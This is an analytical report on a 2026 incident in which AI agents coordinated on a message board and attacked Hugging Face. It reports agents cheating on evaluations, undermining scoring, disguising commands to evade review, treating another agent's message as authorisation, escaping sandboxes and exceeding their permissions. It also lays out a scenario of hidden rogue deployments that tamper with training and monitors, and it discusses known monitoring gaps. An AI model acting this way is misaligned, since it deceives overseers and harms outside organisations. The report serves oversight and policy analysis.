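People who have absorbed all this can make the opposite mistakes, and the most common is probably counting tokens as labour. At five times human speed, an instance writes about 40 tokens a second. In ten days, 1,000 instances would write about 35 billion tokens, as many as people would get through in 1.2 million hours of thinking. But if they used as many tokens per hour of human work as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, they would do only 35,000 to 350,000 person-hours of work. The example's useful share of 10% falls near the middle of that range, before any allowance for waiting or duplicated work.

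The rate also varies with the type of work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, as in searching for security flaws. They are significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an opponent. Some apparent successes on long tasks turned out to be cheating. A single estimate of the useful share of work across a whole operation hides these differences, since a rogue group might be very productive at breaking into computers but close to useless at deciding what to do next.

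Ignoring span and waits also inflates the estimate. People who read "sixty working years" may imagine everything a company of 60 could finish in a year. That company would have a year to wait for deliveries, learn from customers and change its plans, whereas the copies have ten days. The difference hardly matters for a job such as searching a million files, but when a job depends on a series of laboratory results, the 120,000 person-hours may achieve little more than the first few thousand would.

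An estimate also shouldn't assume that every running copy joins in. In July, counting every agent OpenAI had started, instead of the 1,200 or so on the main board, would have given a figure at least 17 times too high. Even on the board, the agent that did most to organise the others complained of "too many duplicate efforts". In *Ajeya Cotra*, Dwarkesh Patel's interview with her on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra says the agents constantly worried about how much budget they had left for their own tasks, which is far from the perfect teamwork that identical copies might suggest.

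### July 2026 in person-hours

The formula can give a rough estimate of the July incident's size, but not a measurement. The low estimate covers only the attack on Hugging Face, from the busiest hour of recruitment on 11 July until early the next morning, when many agents stopped. It counts half of the 700 participants, because some may have helped only briefly. The middle and high estimates cover everything on the main board from its first message on 8 July until Hugging Face cut the agents off.

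| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies active on average | 350 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Speed compared with a person | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Time running | 16 hours | 4½ days | 4½ days |
| Useful share | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Person-hours | 560 | 13,000 | 194,000 |

The low figure happens to equal ten people working for ten days. The high figure, almost 100 working years, is surely too high because it would require all 1,200 agents to have been active from the start. The true figure could be anywhere between the two.

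The 17,600 actions recovered from Hugging Face's logs would have taken a human intruder about 590 hours, assuming two minutes to plan and type each one. That is close to the low estimate, but it is only a partial check because the logs miss much of what the agents did.

The useful share depends on whose purpose counts. In Cotra's account, the agents had a confirmed way to produce the answers to their tests within four hours of the board's start. Judged by their own aim of passing, the next five days were wasted, so the useful share was close to zero. But Hugging Face still had a break-in to clean up. An estimate of possible harm should therefore include all effort that could do damage, even effort that didn't help the agents pass.

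OpenAI's exposure window was much longer, at 69 days. Even an average of 100 agents misusing the company's systems throughout that period, with the speed and useful share of the middle estimate, would have done about 33,000 person-hours of work. That is two and a half times the middle estimate for the entire busy week in July.

### Small rogue deployments and large ones

Four months before the attack, METR had examined what agents inside AI companies could do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity by asking what harmful actions they could take, whether they might try, and whether an attempt could succeed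 against the companies' safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust. A few copies might have run unnoticed for a while, but they could not have hidden a large operation from a company that was looking for one, or survived a serious effort to shut them down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

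METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

The companies had some influence over the report. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. They could also remove private information, and METR mentioned a removal only when it thought the removal mattered to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor important to its assessment, partly to protect its working relationships. It says it stands by its conclusions.

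The July incident fits them fairly well. The agents did far more than OpenAI had allowed, but OpenAI had started them and eventually shut them down. They could not start more agents at will. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if one of them had found an easy way to do so, it would probably have posted the method on the board, and a true rogue deployment would have followed.

Patel wasn't sure the agents had been incapable of it. He cited Hugging Face's account of a group that could restart itself across 11 machines, so removing individual programs would not have stopped it. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters.

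Cotra's overall judgement is more alarming than METR's. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She was surprised by the number of agents and how much they communicated, and by three other things. She had expected the agents to be stealing answers, but found them trying to undermine the scoring itself. They accepted risks to their own tasks for the sake of the group. And on the second-to-last day of the investigation, she and her colleagues discovered that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts.

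She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to hide a lasting rogue deployment inside a company, and that they will probably be capable of it within six months. Perhaps 100 or 1,000 agents would run on computers nobody was watching. They would recruit each new model as the company trained it, or tamper with its training, and interfere with the systems meant to find them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could come to control the company, when governments and armed forces might depend on its models.

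This scenario depends much more on a long exposure window than on speed or a huge number of copies. At the speed and useful share of the first example, 100 agents that stayed hidden for six months would do about 216,000 person-hours of work, nearly twice as much as 1,000 agents in ten days. They would also have time for long chains of steps and for waits too long for a ten-day operation.

Her six-month forecast concerns only the hidden deployment. Some readers misunderstood this and objected that most ways of seizing power, such as an army of robots, would not exist by then. Another reader doubted that "rogue" was the right word for systems that were just trying very hard to complete a task. That may describe their motive well, but it doesn't lessen the harm to Hugging Face.

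Patel finds the basic story very concerning but expects it to unfold more slowly, with AI systems perhaps not speeding up their own development in earnest until the 2030s. Cotra agrees that the timing is very uncertain. She says more time would give people more chances to notice something, but doubts that twice as long would ensure that they do.

"More than halfway" is also hard to interpret, because nobody has a scale for it. Cotra was comparing how many agents cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived. A takeover would also require them to stay hidden for months, and the July agents hardly seemed to consider what people would do next. She suspects that this reflected their situation more than their ability. If they had expected human investigators instead of an automated scorer, they might have tried harder to hide what they were doing.

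METR's finding that agents are weak at stealth counts against her, but it is based on models from February and March, and METR expected rapid change. It tentatively plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

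## Can oversight keep pace with fast, numerous agents?

In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that security leaders should be able to say whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and whether they can shut it down quickly. These are questions about detection time and response time.

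A company that runs its own agents can limit their speed or number, require approval before consequential actions, use software that monitors the agents and can stop a run, or review their work afterwards. The table applies each of these four responses to the earlier example, in which 1,000 copies do 120,000 person-hours of work in ten days, or 500 person-hours of work every hour.

| Response | Exposure window | Work done before the stop | Main cost |
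|---|---|---|---|
| Limit agents to human speed | Still 10 days | 24,000 person-hours | Four-fifths of legitimate output |
| Limit copies to 100 | Still 10 days | 12,000 person-hours | Nine-tenths of legitimate output |
| Approval before consequential actions | None for actions a person refuses; 10 days for the rest | Depends on which actions need approval | Waiting and human attention |
| Automated watching that stops the run within an hour | 1 hour, if the software notices | 500 person-hours | Computing power and false alarms |
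| Review afterwards | Still 10 days | 120,000 person-hours | Labour, and damage that nobody can undo |

### Limits and approvals

A limit on speed or copies reduces what agents can do before anyone notices a problem, even one nobody foresaw, though it doesn't help anyone notice sooner. Cutting the number of copies from 1,000 to 100 leaves the longest chain of dependent steps the group can finish in ten days at 1,200 human hours, while slowing the agents to human speed reduces it to 240. Limiting speed therefore makes more sense if the worry is a long, careful plan, and limiting copies if it is thousands of simultaneous break-in attempts.

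Either limit burdens the company every day, even when nothing is wrong. A smaller group may also be harder to notice, and a limit applies only to instances the company starts itself.

Requiring approval can prevent an action altogether. At the pace Anthropic reported for August, 30,000 agents make about 32 million decisions a day. If one decision in a thousand needed approval and a person took two minutes to review each one, the company would need to staff about 135 eight-hour shifts a day. Each agent would request approval roughly every 22 hours. A ten-minute wait would take up less than 1% of its time, while a 12-hour wait until morning would take up about a third.

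Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions are consequential. Breaking into another company's server obviously is, but the first note that led to OpenAI's message board only asked for a missing file and probably wouldn't have been counted as consequential.

The agent also has to know whose approval counts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems and recognised that it shouldn't. Another agent then wrote GO on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Software that blocked the action until a person approved it would be safer, because it would rely less on the agent's judgement.

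### Watching with authority to stop

Automated monitoring can shorten both parts of the exposure window. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rules the company adopted after the July attack. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

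Under the second rule, staff who want a run to continue after one of the most serious alerts must show that the alert was false. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated a genuine alert and advised that the run could continue. If that alert had counted as one of the most serious, they could not have met the new requirement.

If both half-hours ran in full, the 1,000 copies would do about 500 person-hours of work before the pause. But the hour starts only when the monitoring detects something. OpenAI eventually wants to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person, which would remove most of the second half-hour.

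OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. On fixed hardware, that means about a sixth fewer agents, a much smaller loss than from either limit in the table. False alarms could be a bigger burden. At 32 million decisions a day, a monitor that wrongly raised a top-level alarm on one decision in a million would produce about 32 false alarms a day, and staff would have half an hour for each.

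OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the system works, because OpenAI had used the investigation's findings to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. A simpler problem was that OpenAI was not monitoring the evaluations from which the agents attacked, although it was already monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

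Outsiders have since found other gaps. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

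Later review can catch some of what monitoring misses. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Those organisations can change their passwords and look for damage, but they can't take back data that somebody has already copied. If an agent is still active, a review also shortens the exposure, but only once the reviewer reaches that part of the record.

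### What stock exchanges learned about automatic stops

Stock exchanges have long used *circuit breakers*, rules that pause trading when prices move too far. US exchanges introduced new versions in 2013 in response to the Flash Crash.

| Rule | Trigger | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market, first two levels | The S&P 500 falls 7%, then 13%, below the previous day's close, before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes each |
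| Whole market, third level | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |
| Single shares | Trading is stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of a price band, usually 5% either side of the recent average for large companies | 5 minutes |

The old market-wide rule paused trading only if the Dow Jones index fell 10%, which it didn't do in the Flash Crash. The new rule first paused trading in March 2020, on four days when the S&P 500 fell 7% as the coronavirus spread. The index didn't fall 13% on any of those days, which would have triggered a second pause. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the pauses had calmed trading, and found no significant sign of traders rushing to sell as prices neared the limit. But the exchanges were partly judging their own system, and the index still closed 12% down on 16 March despite that day's pause.

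China had a much worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early twice in the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) offers an explanation, which economists call the magnet effect. In the paper's mathematical model, traders who expect a halt try to sell before it comes, which makes prices more volatile near the limit and the halt more likely. The small gap between China's two limits probably made the effect worse, since traders came back from the pause knowing that another 2% fall would leave them unable to sell.

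On 24 August 2015, traders struggled to price some funds because a fund's value depends on the shares it holds, and trading in those shares was paused. The US Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and funds.

An AI company could copy the short pause more easily than the trigger. It can save an agent's task history and restart the agent later, so a brief stop usually does little more than delay the work. But an exchange can watch a public price, while no single number measures how dangerous agents' behaviour is. Pausing some agents could also disrupt others that depend on their work, much as the pauses in 2015 disrupted the funds. Agents that expected a pause might hurry to finish first, as traders do in the model, and a company could test whether they do before relying on such a limit.

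### When AI does the watching

The investigation of the July attack shows how much people already rely on AI to examine other AI. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts, and the three investigators had six days on site. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, one person reading at 240 words a minute would need about 34 working years to read them all.

The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI provided for free. Their analysis agents, often organised in large nested groups, wrote well over a thousand pages. These reports created a second reading problem because they were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. As a result, the investigators often had to trust conclusions they couldn't check in full.

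They discovered some of the agents' mistakes only after a while, and expect that others remain. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the summaries may have been too charitable about the attackers' reasoning and deception. Changing the instructions helped somewhat.

The investigators weren't sure the analysis agents were honest. Instances of the same model had joined the attack, and the investigators worried that reading about the collaboration might encourage the analysis agents to collude too. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught any. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says the investigators don't believe the model deceived them but have no way to confirm it.

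More time with better data helped the investigators a lot. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on site but invited them back twice, and they substantially revised their report each time. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later received nearly 1,200 chosen by a broader search. They still think they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

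After commercial models refused to help, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a different developer. A different developer's model is probably less likely to protect the agents it examines, although models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Using an open-weight model also kept stolen credentials and other attack data on the company's own computers. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it.

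Those shared mistakes limit how much a second overseer can add. If one overseer misses 10% of harmful actions, a second with the same miss rate but independent errors would cut the share that both miss to 1%. If the second missed exactly the same actions as the first, the share would stay at 10%, even though the company was paying for two overseers.

Oversight can also be fast but start too late to prevent harm. CyberScoop argues that detection at Hugging Face came too late to stop the attack and only limited the damage. Quick analysis afterwards helped with the clean-up.

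Even so, OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Human reviewers can't grow in number as fast as agents can, so it is hard to see an alternative to AI for routine monitoring. People could concentrate on checking whether the AI overseers work.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators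 the same access as employees.

### Legal duties and deadlines

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, but the article sets no time limits for these actions.

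The article covers certain uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. The Act mostly excludes testing inside a company before a system reaches the market, so the article would probably not have covered the July evaluations. The article also does not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

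Other rules set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary code; the legal duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
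| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These deadlines are long compared with the time agents take to act. An agent that makes a decision every 80 seconds makes about 3,200 in 72 hours and 16,200 in 15 days. The deadlines also start only when the company discovers the incident or recognises its model's part in it, so they don't limit how long detection takes. A company can file its report on time while the activity continues.

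If the same deadlines had run from the alert on 27 June, the 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the agents first got private data from Hugging Face. The 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, the day after they got it. But the staff who advised that the run could continue had not recognised a serious incident, so they probably would not have reported one. The law might not have required a report either. Most of SB 53's incident categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, although one covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

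If the deadlines in the table had been counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, its public announcement the next day would have come well within all of them.

A reporting deadline may help other organisations more than the company that reports. Hugging Face published its account while OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI took four more days to connect the two. A regulator with reports from both companies might have connected them sooner, if someone there had read the reports.

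### The case for slowing down, and its price

OpenAI's position after July was that security and other safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Safeguards that fast would preserve most of the agents' value. A company that held its agents to human speed would lose four-fifths of their work in the running example, and its competitors might not do the same. But fast safeguards take time to build, and until then a company must either run agents without them or wait. OpenAI says that pacing capabilities may be necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks.

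It has paused work more than once. Immediately after the July incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed the work piece by piece. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

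The August pause didn't prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, which implies that the 11-day pause began around 20 September. The Straits Times reports that the new rules barred internet access during training.

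OpenAI spent part of those 11 days having teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in the company's own settings that let them get out, move between systems and reach the internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, so the pause also had some value outside OpenAI. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

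Pauses are expensive for a company whose rivals keep working. When OpenAI announced the August pause, some of its investors were reportedly already disappointed. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic's revenue had passed $11.5 billion. Some sceptics wondered whether safety might become an excuse to pause training runs that were going badly, since outsiders would struggle to tell the real reason.

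Anthropic has since slowed down as well. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company has delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the delay is six weeks, which chief executive Dario Amodei calls "very substantial", and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work. Anthropic says it made the decision independently of any safety incident.

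Delaying pretraining postpones more capable agents and gives the company time to improve its oversight before they arrive, but it does not slow the agents already at work.

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both want rules that would apply to their competitors. On 30 November, hours after Amodei published his proposals for legislation, OpenAI proposed common safety standards that would require a company to show it had adequate safeguards before a model passed a set level of capability. OpenAI argued that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had decided to pause without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Shared rules would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. Cotra reached a similar conclusion from the July investigation, telling Axios that the rules would have to be enforced "uniformly and fairly".

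OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently verify the figures it has published.

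Anthropic's most specific commitment is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and it may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). How much this helps depends on what people look for during those two weeks. At OpenAI, a team first saw agents on the message board 32 days before an alert led anyone to investigate.
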